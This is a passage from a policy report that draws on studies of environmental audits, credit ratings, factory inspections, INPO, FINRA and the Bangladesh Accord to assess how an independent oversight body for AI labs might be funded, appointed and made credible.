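Who asked for the audit may matter too. Each ISO 14001 facility sought certification for itself, while Responsible Care imposed it on every member at once. A manager who has volunteered for an audit is more likely to act on the results than one whose trade association has ordered it. Researchers can correct for some of this difference statistically, but only by assuming they know what drives firms to join. Design, timing and method all differ between the two cases, and no study separates their effects.

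### Expulsion, inspection and share prices

If audits alone do little, the threat of expulsion might make them more effective. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarises his and Nash's comparison of four trade-association programmes, which used a sample of more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

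Lenox offers expulsion as a speculative explanation, and four programmes are too few to establish it. The industries differed in many other ways, and an association whose members are mostly clean may find it easier to expel the rest. Still, the theory of adverse selection predicts this result. Expulsion is rare because trade associations depend on their members' support, and an expelled firm can go on benefiting from the industry's reputation without contributing to it. Antitrust law limits the alternatives, because regulators may see fines among competitors as collusion.

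Government inspectors can apply some of the pressure that a trade association can't. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties or already had a poor record.

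That last result weakens the case that self-regulation will reform the worst firms. The finding about threats also complicates the idea that a regulatory threat makes voluntary oversight work. A threat may persuade a firm to sign up, but regular inspection seems to matter more for whether the firm follows through. Short and Toffel could not assign threats or inspections at random, so firms that signed under threat may have differed from others in ways the data did not capture.

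Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm lowered the share prices of other chemical firms, and that this effect shrank after the industry began its voluntary programme, Responsible Care. Firms therefore had a financial reason to join the programme and keep it going, even if it did little for the environment.

The share prices alone don't show whether investors were right to trust the programme. If membership did prevent accidents, investors had good reason to worry less about the other firms. They could also have been reacting to the EPA's emissions data, which became available at about the same time and made it easier to tell companies apart.

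### What carries over to a few large AI labs

The firms that joined Responsible Care most readily were large, famous and specialised, as some AI labs are. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so they would suffer badly if the public turned against the whole industry. Google and Meta earn most of their money elsewhere and have somewhat less at stake. Lenox found that the free riders in the chemical industry were mostly small firms or firms with little chemical production, and speculated that their absence would not much worry outsiders. Outsiders would notice if one of the five or six leading AI labs stayed out, so getting all of them to join should be easier than it was in an industry with 1,500 firms.

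Expulsion is harder to transfer to AI. An association of 150 chemical companies can lose one and carry on, but an AI oversight body with five members would lose a fifth of its coverage and perhaps a fifth of its income. A lab that knew this could ignore the threat of expulsion. But expelling a leading lab would make international news, so the penalty would harm the lab more if the body used it. Funding that doesn't depend on the number of members would make expulsion easier.

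The disappointing results of certification are probably the most useful warning for AI. Responsible Care's auditors confirmed that companies had management systems, but emissions didn't measurably change. An auditor who confirms that a lab has a safety policy and a committee to administer it is doing much the same job. Testing the lab's models, or checking whether it delayed a release when its own policy required a delay, would be closer to measuring emissions. This suggests that an oversight body's powers should cover such checks, however independent its auditors are. Randomised experiments give better evidence on the separate question of whether auditors who depend on the audited firm for their fees report honestly.

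Unlike AI labs, chemical firms also had a public record of the harm they did, in common units, for every plant and every year. Without the EPA's data, nobody could have shown that Responsible Care's members were dirtier than their peers. King and Lenox warned that their study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI labs publish test results, but safety test scores measure harm much less directly than the weight of a toxic chemical leaving a factory. A weak oversight body for AI could therefore keep an undeserved reputation for longer than Responsible Care did.

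Better data would not fully solve the problem, because there are too few labs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt a programme at the same time, leaving no similar firms outside it for comparison. If six labs accept the same overseer in the same month, a statistician can't separate the overseer's effect from that of a new law or a frightening accident around the same time. If they join at different times, six firms are still far too few for the methods that economists applied to thousands of chemical plants.

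## Experiments on who pays and appoints the overseer, and whom people trust

The studies of Responsible Care had to compare firms that chose to join with firms that didn't, and the two groups may have already differed in other ways. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning firms to different kinds of auditor. Economists ran such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, and it is probably the best evidence on whether auditors report more honestly when the firms they audit no longer choose and pay them.

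### The auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

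The safeguards didn't work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them only cursorily.

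In 2009 and 2010, with the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues changed the audit rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

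The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat readings showed that 59% did. Most of the reported readings (73%) were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

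The new rules cut false passes by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Of the particulate readings, 39% still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. At least for routine measurements like these, an auditor's working terms seem to matter more than the auditor's character.

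Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

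The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. A securely funded, fully independent AI evaluator might likewise have little effect if nobody penalises labs that receive bad reports.

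### Why the experiment can't single out the payer

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not which part of it did. Auditors may have become honest only because the colleges were repeating their readings, in which case the plants could have gone on choosing and paying them. Or random assignment alone may have made the auditors honest. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have needed a separate group of plants for each part, and 473 plants were too few for that.

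Some of the parts might have no effect on their own. Duflo and colleagues point out that if a central pool pays but the plant still picks the auditor, an auditor can still win work through a reputation for leniency. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment isn't enough if the fee is too low to cover proper measurements.

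There are two hints that checking the auditors was important. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate if a college had recently repeated one of their readings. The researchers had not randomised either of these changes, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

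The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that a central fund makes overseers honest. An industry-wide fund for AI oversight would copy only one part of the package. Funding proposals most often leave out a second team that repeats some of the overseer's work without warning. For an AI evaluator, that could mean another evaluator rerunning a random sample of its tests.

Repeating the work needn't be very expensive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and brought benefits of $7,300, though they describe these figures as far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

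### Credit ratings before and after 1974

The credit-rating industry offers a cleaner test of payment alone. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they didn't arrange the change but can still compare outcomes before and after it.

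*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond safety can't easily explain why S&P caught up, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

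S&P's ratings rose by an average of only about 20% of one rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if it was trying to please its new customers.

But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. A company that hires an agency may give it more private information, which could matter a lot for a weak borrower. Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, Jiang and colleagues had no repeat measurement to show which ratings were right. Their study is good evidence that payment affects judgments, but weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate.

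Investors seem to allow for the conflict of interest that arises when an issuer pays for its own rating. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James) finds that investors discount an issuer-paid rating when it is more favorable than an investor-paid one. They can do this only because two agencies rated the same company under different payment models. Outsiders who see only one report on an AI lab can't make that comparison.

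Raters can be biased even when the companies they rate don't pay them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors are biased towards the positions those investors hold. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An overseer funded by donations could similarly favour its donors' views, so it too needs outsiders who can check its work.

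### Factory inspections

Clothing brands and other large buyers often require their suppliers to meet labour standards and hire auditing companies to check. These audits can fail badly. Auditors certified the working conditions at a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there in 2012 killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one company carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors recorded an average of 5.9 violations when the supplier or its agent paid and 6.5 when the buyer paid, a difference of about 8%. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same supplier, so the difference can't simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that the supplier's record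 didn't affect this decision.

But nobody repeated these inspections, so the auditors may not have missed any violations. A factory that pays for its own audit might prepare more carefully and have fewer violations to find. Short and colleagues also did not design their study to isolate the effect of who paid. They were studying other influences on auditors and included payment only as a background variable.

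Payment seems to have a much smaller effect here than the whole package had in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the buyer still wanted to know about violations and could take its business elsewhere, whereas the Gujarat regulator had stopped relying on the audits. If so, a lab's payments will do less damage when someone else with power over the auditor reads the reports carefully.

Audit teams also recorded 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had inspected the factory before. In some cases, training had a larger effect than payment. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

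Short and Toffel review many studies in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and conclude that auditors are more lenient when they have a long relationship with the firm, can sell it other services or face more competition. A larger supply of AI evaluators would therefore have a drawback, because a lab could more easily find a lenient one. Assigning evaluators to labs would prevent labs from choosing a lenient one.

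Frequent rotation, however, gives auditors less time to learn a client's affairs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when this learning takes a lot of time. It surely does at AI labs, so a fixed term of a few years may be a reasonable compromise.

### Which overseers people find legitimate

People can distrust an accurate overseer or trust one that is wrong. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about real, divisive posts. Each user saw four decisions, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users respectively, but the researchers had decided at random whether each post stayed up. Users then answered five questions, such as whether the process was fair and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers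 gave a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. They also scored about one point higher than contractors, but that difference could have been due to chance. Whether users agreed with the decision mattered far more and could change the score by about 7.4 points. An overseer that rules on controversial questions will therefore look illegitimate to many people, however well its founders design it.

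Independence mattered less to users than the researchers had expected. Of those who thought expert panels were the most impartial, only 8% gave independence as a reason. Half of those who trusted the panels most mentioned the experts' training and knowledge. Users may have taken a panel's independence for granted, since 25% worried that contractors would carry out the platform's agenda but only 2% worried that panels would.

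Pan and colleagues kept their descriptions short and did not vary who paid or appointed the experts, so the experiment can't show how users would react to learning that Facebook had paid and appointed them. It suggests that a company could gain some public approval just by recruiting impressive experts. That would make approval a poor guide to whether the experts can act against the company.

People also distinguish between impartiality and trustworthiness. About half of the users called the algorithm the most impartial process, but only 30% called it the most trustworthy.

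### Whom the public would trust with AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with randomly varied features, and chose one from each pair. Proposals that put government in charge beat self-regulation by technology firms, but only by about 3 percentage points. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation won by 12 points.

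The preference for government came from respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents could not choose an independent body, so the experiment is little evidence of how they would compare one with a government agency.

Pollsters have asked about independent bodies more directly. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies and 51% for federal agencies. The survey covered 2,036 people, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Brundage and colleagues cite other polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing.

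Americans in Fathom's poll trusted companies more than federal agencies, while those in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred government to self-regulation. Both results can be right, because people may want government to have the final say without trusting it much.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 Americans in the spring of 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The list included governments, private firms and partnerships, but not independent experts. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

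Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (June 2026) found that 89% of Americans favoured legally requiring independent review before companies deploy the most powerful AI systems. This is good evidence that mandatory review is popular, but people who want a law may not be satisfied with a voluntary body.

### Whether firms would accept these terms

These studies are much more relevant to the credibility of oversight than to its spread. In Gujarat the law required the audits, and a plant that didn't submit one risked being closed and losing its water and electricity. The researchers chose by lottery which plants got the stricter rules, and didn't need the plants' consent. Industry had sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audit requirement.

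Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. The new rules made no clear difference to this share. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the usual arrangement. Such plants would have even more reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, because honest reports would harm them the most.

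The experiment also didn't test whether firms would pay for independent auditors, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. The plants under the new rules didn't have to contribute, whereas AI labs would have to pay into an industry-wide fund.

The factories in the supply-chain study also had little choice, since most big brands make audits a condition of doing business. Bond issuers had more freedom, and S&P's switch gave them slightly better ratings. A lab might be more willing to join a body that depended on it for income. Jiang and colleagues measured how ratings changed but not how many companies sought them, so their study can't show how strongly this attracts companies. Better evidence on joining comes from industries where firms could refuse.

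## Case histories of oversight bodies that came to cover most of an industry

Every American nuclear power company belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law requires it. American stockbrokers joined their own self-regulator in large numbers decades before Congress made membership compulsory. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh, about 200 clothing companies signed a safety agreement that unions could enforce against them, while fewer than thirty chose a looser scheme. Each of these bodies followed a disaster or crisis, but firms joined and stayed for different reasons.

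### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards alongside a stricter government regulator, and two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of what followed, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. As the title suggests, the utilities had learned that one company's accident could threaten them all.

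INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling, describes inspection teams of about twenty people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. Each team spends two weeks at the plant and grades it from 1 (best) to 5.

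Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade, which the public never sees. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain the grade on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

On paper, INPO's funding and appointments seem to give it little independence from the companies it oversees. In a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, INPO explains that its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies. The board approves the annual dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each member has and provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million.

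This arrangement is less compromised than the one in Gujarat, where each plant hired its own auditor. A utility can't choose a more lenient inspector, and the other utilities want INPO to find a dangerous plant before it ruins them too. But they have less reason to want INPO to expose a weakness they all share.

Insurance gives members another reason to take INPO seriously. Utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for plants with the best INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. By 2011 none had tried. INPO can also suspend a member, but its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that it had never needed to. Membership fell from 27 companies in 2007 to 22 in 2025, but only because fewer companies held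 licences.

### How INPO handled Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's power came at Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 inspectors found that its performance was declining, and a year later they gave it a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's top executives and met them privately. The grade improved to a 4 in late 1986.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after engineers reported that operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional, and they had told management first, without result. Witnesses later described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

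More than two years of confidential warnings had therefore failed. In Pate's chronology, Peach Bottom ran for over a year after getting a 5 from INPO, and the NRC acted on the reports about sleeping operators. This doesn't support the account of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown and that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown.

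INPO was much more forceful after the shutdown. In January 1988 Pate wrote a twelve-page letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. He blamed senior management for the plant's problems and complained that nobody at headquarters had been held to account. He also dismissed the company's reorganisation, because the managers in charge were mostly the same. Most importantly, he asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

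Austin, the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC with a note saying that management accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response (Austin 1988). He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. By then the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million. Later that year the NRC also fined the company, and said the fine was the largest ever for a utility (NRC 1988).

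INPO's criticism clearly mattered, but it worked only after a government agency had closed the plant and INPO had shared its findings beyond the executives. It's hard to know whether the same letter would have removed anyone in 1986, while the plant was still earning money. Other utilities learned that INPO would go over a chief executive's head, which may have made its later private warnings more effective.

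### Whether INPO made plants safer

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at over 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

These are INPO's figures, and they can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a commercial reason to keep their plants running. Every operator was a member, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry.

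There have also been serious lapses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. One of INPO's main jobs is to share operating experience among plants, but an NRC task force found that Davis-Besse, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to properly review relevant experience from other reactors.

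Confidentiality probably helps INPO get honest answers, because plant workers can admit mistakes without having them made public. In a presentation on why INPO works, James Ellis, who ran it in 2007, listed confidentiality among the things that hold members accountable, along with numerical grades and insurance rates. But secrecy also gives the public little reason to believe INPO, since outsiders can't tell which plants have bad grades or whether those plants improve. The NRC partly makes up for this, because it does its own inspections and can observe some of INPO's. INPO must also make sure that the NRC hears of any breach of federal rules that INPO discovers.

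The accident explains why the utilities founded INPO when they did, but insurance and the NRC seem to better explain why none has left in over four decades. AI labs could copy the private meeting of chief executives fairly easily, but an insurer that charges more for a bad grade or a regulator that can close a plant would be much harder to recreate.

### Stockbrokers and the Maloney Act

The stock market crash of 1929 and the depression that followed led Congress to create the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934. The stock exchanges already policed their members, but thousands of dealers traded outside them. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the system of industry codes under which many businesses, including securities dealers, had regulated themselves. Potter recounts in *FINRA* how the securities industry worked to keep its own system of self-regulation.

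The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed securities dealers to form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. This was known at the time as "cooperative regulation", according to FINRA's *Our History*. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*.

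Membership was still voluntary, but members could deal with each other at wholesale prices, while non-members had to pay retail. The SEC Historical Society calls this a government-approved cartel. Competitors who arranged such a discount among themselves would have risked antitrust prosecution. In the terms of the earlier example with four labs, Congress had raised the cost of staying outside so far that few firms could afford it.

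Some dealers stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC regulated them directly. In 1983, after the association had already recruited most of the industry, Congress ended that option and required nearly all firms that deal with the public to join. In 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

### How FINRA works, and what its critics say

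FINRA licenses brokers, examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion is a far stronger penalty here than in the chemical industry, because a firm that loses its membership generally can't keep selling securities to the public. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties on appeal.

Member firms pay most of FINRA's costs through fees that rise with firm size. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects and does regulatory work under contract for stock exchanges and other clients. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, put FINRA's income from such contracts at $126 million a year. Keeping the fines could tempt a regulator to punish firms for the money. FINRA replies that it doesn't set a target for fines, which removes the crudest form of the temptation, but it still has a financial interest in the outcome.

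The industry once had much more control. In the early years member firms elected the board through fourteen districts, and committee members worked without pay. In the 1990s it emerged that dealers had colluded to keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices for shares, at their customers' expense. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, points out that the NASD had known the facts for a substantial time and done nothing.

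The SEC believed at the time that self-regulation benefits from the industry's expertise but must put investors first. The association then gave outsiders more seats. FINRA's board had 23 members in 2017, and its "public governors", who must not have significant ties to the industry, outnumber the industry governors.

The Heritage Foundation argues that FINRA is no longer a true self-regulator, although officials and commentators still call it one. PIABA worries that some public governors are not independent enough to protect the public. Both may be right, because a board that its members no longer control may still fail to defend their customers vigorously. PIABA's concern seems more serious, because the old association covered most of the industry for half a century and still ignored price-fixing by its own members.

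Law mattered more here than in the nuclear case. It gave members their price advantage, made the association's penalties effective and eventually required brokers to join. The AI companies reportedly planning a body modelled on FINRA can copy its committees and fee schedule on their own, but brokers probably didn't join because of those.

### Clothing brands after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Five months earlier, a fire at the Tazreen factory had killed at least 117 people. According to The Daily Star's *Thinking beyond Accord and Alliance*, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year agreement, three weeks after the collapse.

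Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected the factories that supplied the brands and published what they found. If a factory refused to make repairs, every company in the Accord had to stop buying from it. Each company paid a yearly fee based on how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to a maximum of $500,000. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee in charge, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency.

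A union that thought a brand was breaking its promises could complain to the committee and then go to arbitration, in which private judges make a binding decision. The union could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce that decision.

Two months later, Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and pressed them to make repairs, but unions did not sign it and could not take its members to arbitration. An opinion article in The Daily Star argues that the Alliance left the brands in full control of inspections and that Gap and Walmart preferred it because the Accord would have exposed them to lawsuits.

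| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 200 | Fewer than 30 |
| Unions | Half the committee's voting seats | Not parties to the agreement |
| Who could take a brand to arbitration | Unions | No union |
| Share of known hazards repaired by late 2018 | About 90% | About 90% |
| What followed | New binding agreements from 2018 | Closed at the end of 2018 |

The unions used their power in 2016, when two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought claims against two brands for failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired in time. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win* called these claims the first tests of the Accord's enforcement. The tribunal in The Hague, whose proceedings are described by the law firm Pogust Goodhead (2021), let both claims go forward. Both brands then settled, one for $2.3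 million.

The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* reports that lawyers began to warn companies that the commitments could have far-reaching consequences. The warnings did not cause companies to leave in large numbers. A second Accord took effect in 2018, and an International Accord followed in September 2021. The Daily Star's *Renewed calls for major brands to sign Accord* reports that the International Accord had 186 companies by the tenth anniversary of the Tazreen fire. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* describes a further binding agreement for Bangladesh in November 2023.

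In 2020 the Accord handed its inspections to a Bangladeshi body in which factory owners hold a third of the seats and brands and unions hold the rest. Because the factories now have a say over their own inspectors, the brands' separate, enforceable promises to the unions matter more.

The similar repair rates are some evidence against the view that binding terms made the difference. But the Accord covered many more factories, and the two rates are not independent, because a good number of factories supplied members of both schemes. The threat of losing the Accord's buyers may have led to repairs that the Alliance also counted. Under both schemes, factories finished many repairs long after the original deadlines.

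### Why the more binding scheme drew more companies

The theory in the earlier sections suggests the opposite result, with most companies choosing the less demanding scheme. Ahlquist and Mosley found that retailers, well-known brands, companies with publicly traded owners, and companies that bought more from Bangladesh were more likely to sign one agreement or the other. American companies were less likely to sign the Accord.

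The most convincing explanation is that the Accord satisfied the unions and campaigners who were pressing brands, which the Alliance could not do. The unions had agreed to the Accord's terms, so a brand that signed could expect its critics to turn to companies that hadn't. Years later, campaigners were still pressing the brands connected with Tazreen to join. A company that chose the Alliance kept more control but got less relief from this pressure. The Tuck School of Business likewise lists the coercive power of campaign groups as an alternative to the threat of regulation.

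This would also help explain the split between European and American companies. European brands typically deal with stronger unions at home, while American companies have more reason to fear lawsuits. A Swedish retailer might therefore accept the same binding clause that Walmart rejects. Still, the Accord had some fifteen American members, so nationality alone did not determine which companies joined.

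Membership also became more useful as more brands joined, because a factory can't easily replace most of its customers. A single brand that threatens to leave an unsafe factory may only lose a supplier to a competitor. The sliding fees let small brands join cheaply.

Although the Accord was binding, the brands that signed it also gave up little control over their own products. The engineers inspected the suppliers' buildings, not the brands' offices or designs. The factories had to carry out the repairs, and the brands had to help make sure that money was available. An AI lab under a similar agreement would both sign it and be inspected, so it would have more to lose.

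Counting companies also makes the Accord look more dominant than it was. Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of American clothing imports from Bangladesh, by volume, to members of either scheme. Some of the rest may have come from members in shipments the researchers couldn't trace. Even so, the fact that the Accord recruited well-known brands doesn't mean that it, or the two schemes together, covered most of the American market.

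### What successful cases can't show

INPO, FINRA and the Accord appear here because they attracted many members, so they are poor evidence about what causes a body to spread. If forty industries suffered a disaster and only three created a lasting oversight body, someone who studied just those three would find that a disaster came before each body, but would miss the thirty-seven disasters that produced none.

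In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon offshore drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill urged the industry to create something like INPO, but expected this to be harder because oil companies were more varied than nuclear utilities, used less standardised technology and had more secrets to protect from rivals. The commission also noted that oil companies would want assurances about antitrust law. AI labs resemble oil companies more than utilities in at least one respect, since they compete fiercely through technology that they keep secret.

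Comparing firms within a case gives somewhat better evidence, because more of their circumstances are the same. European and American brands faced the same disaster but tended to choose different schemes, which suggests that what a company stood to lose by staying out of the Accord mattered more than the disaster itself. Thousands of dealers joined the NASD in 1939, before the law required it, which also suggests that what firms stood to lose by staying out mattered. In both cases, though, the firms may also have differed in other ways.

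The cases give little reason to think that an oversight body needs a particular appointment rule or level of openness to spread. Utility executives run INPO and keep its grades secret, while the Accord published its inspections and gave unions half the votes. All three bodies charged larger members more. That may make joining easier for small firms, but many unsuccessful schemes probably did the same.

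These bodies' failures are better evidence of their credibility than their membership figures. INPO knew that Peach Bottom was badly run, and the NASD knew that dealers were colluding. Both bodies answered to the industry they oversaw, and in both cases a federal agency had to force a change. The Accord's safeguard was the unions on its committee, which had no reason to protect the brands and could take them to arbitration without waiting for a government to act.

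## Case histories of oversight bodies that major firms avoided or replaced

Even after a scandal, an industry's major firms may avoid a shared overseer or set up their own. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded a human rights body for internet companies in 2008, and no other company joined for three years. After a scandal over phone hacking by British journalists, the government created a way to approve press regulators, but most large newspaper publishers joined a regulator that never applied for approval. When environmental groups helped create a certificate for well-managed forests, the American timber industry started its own.

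### The Global Network Initiative

In the mid-2000s, American internet companies were criticized for cooperating with the Chinese government. Yahoo had handed over data about the journalist Shi Tao that led to his arrest and conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Members of Congress attacked the companies at a 2006 hearing and proposed a law against such cooperation, but it never passed. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) followed in October 2008, after what its *Fact Sheet* (2024) describes as two years of negotiations. Its members are companies, human rights groups, investors and academics.

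Member companies of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) promise to limit the harm when governments tell them to censor users or hand over user data. Every two to three years, an outside assessor reviews each company's procedures and, typically, eight examples of how it applied them. The GNI's board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort and improving over time. The board cannot overrule a company's answer to a particular government. According to the GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, it can set corrective steps for a company that falls short, place it under special review or eventually expel it.

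A company has a good deal of control over its own assessment under the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024). It picks an assessor from an accredited pool and negotiates the price. It may write the first draft of most of the report, which the assessor then checks. The company also has two chances to remove confidential material before the report reaches the GNI's reviewers.

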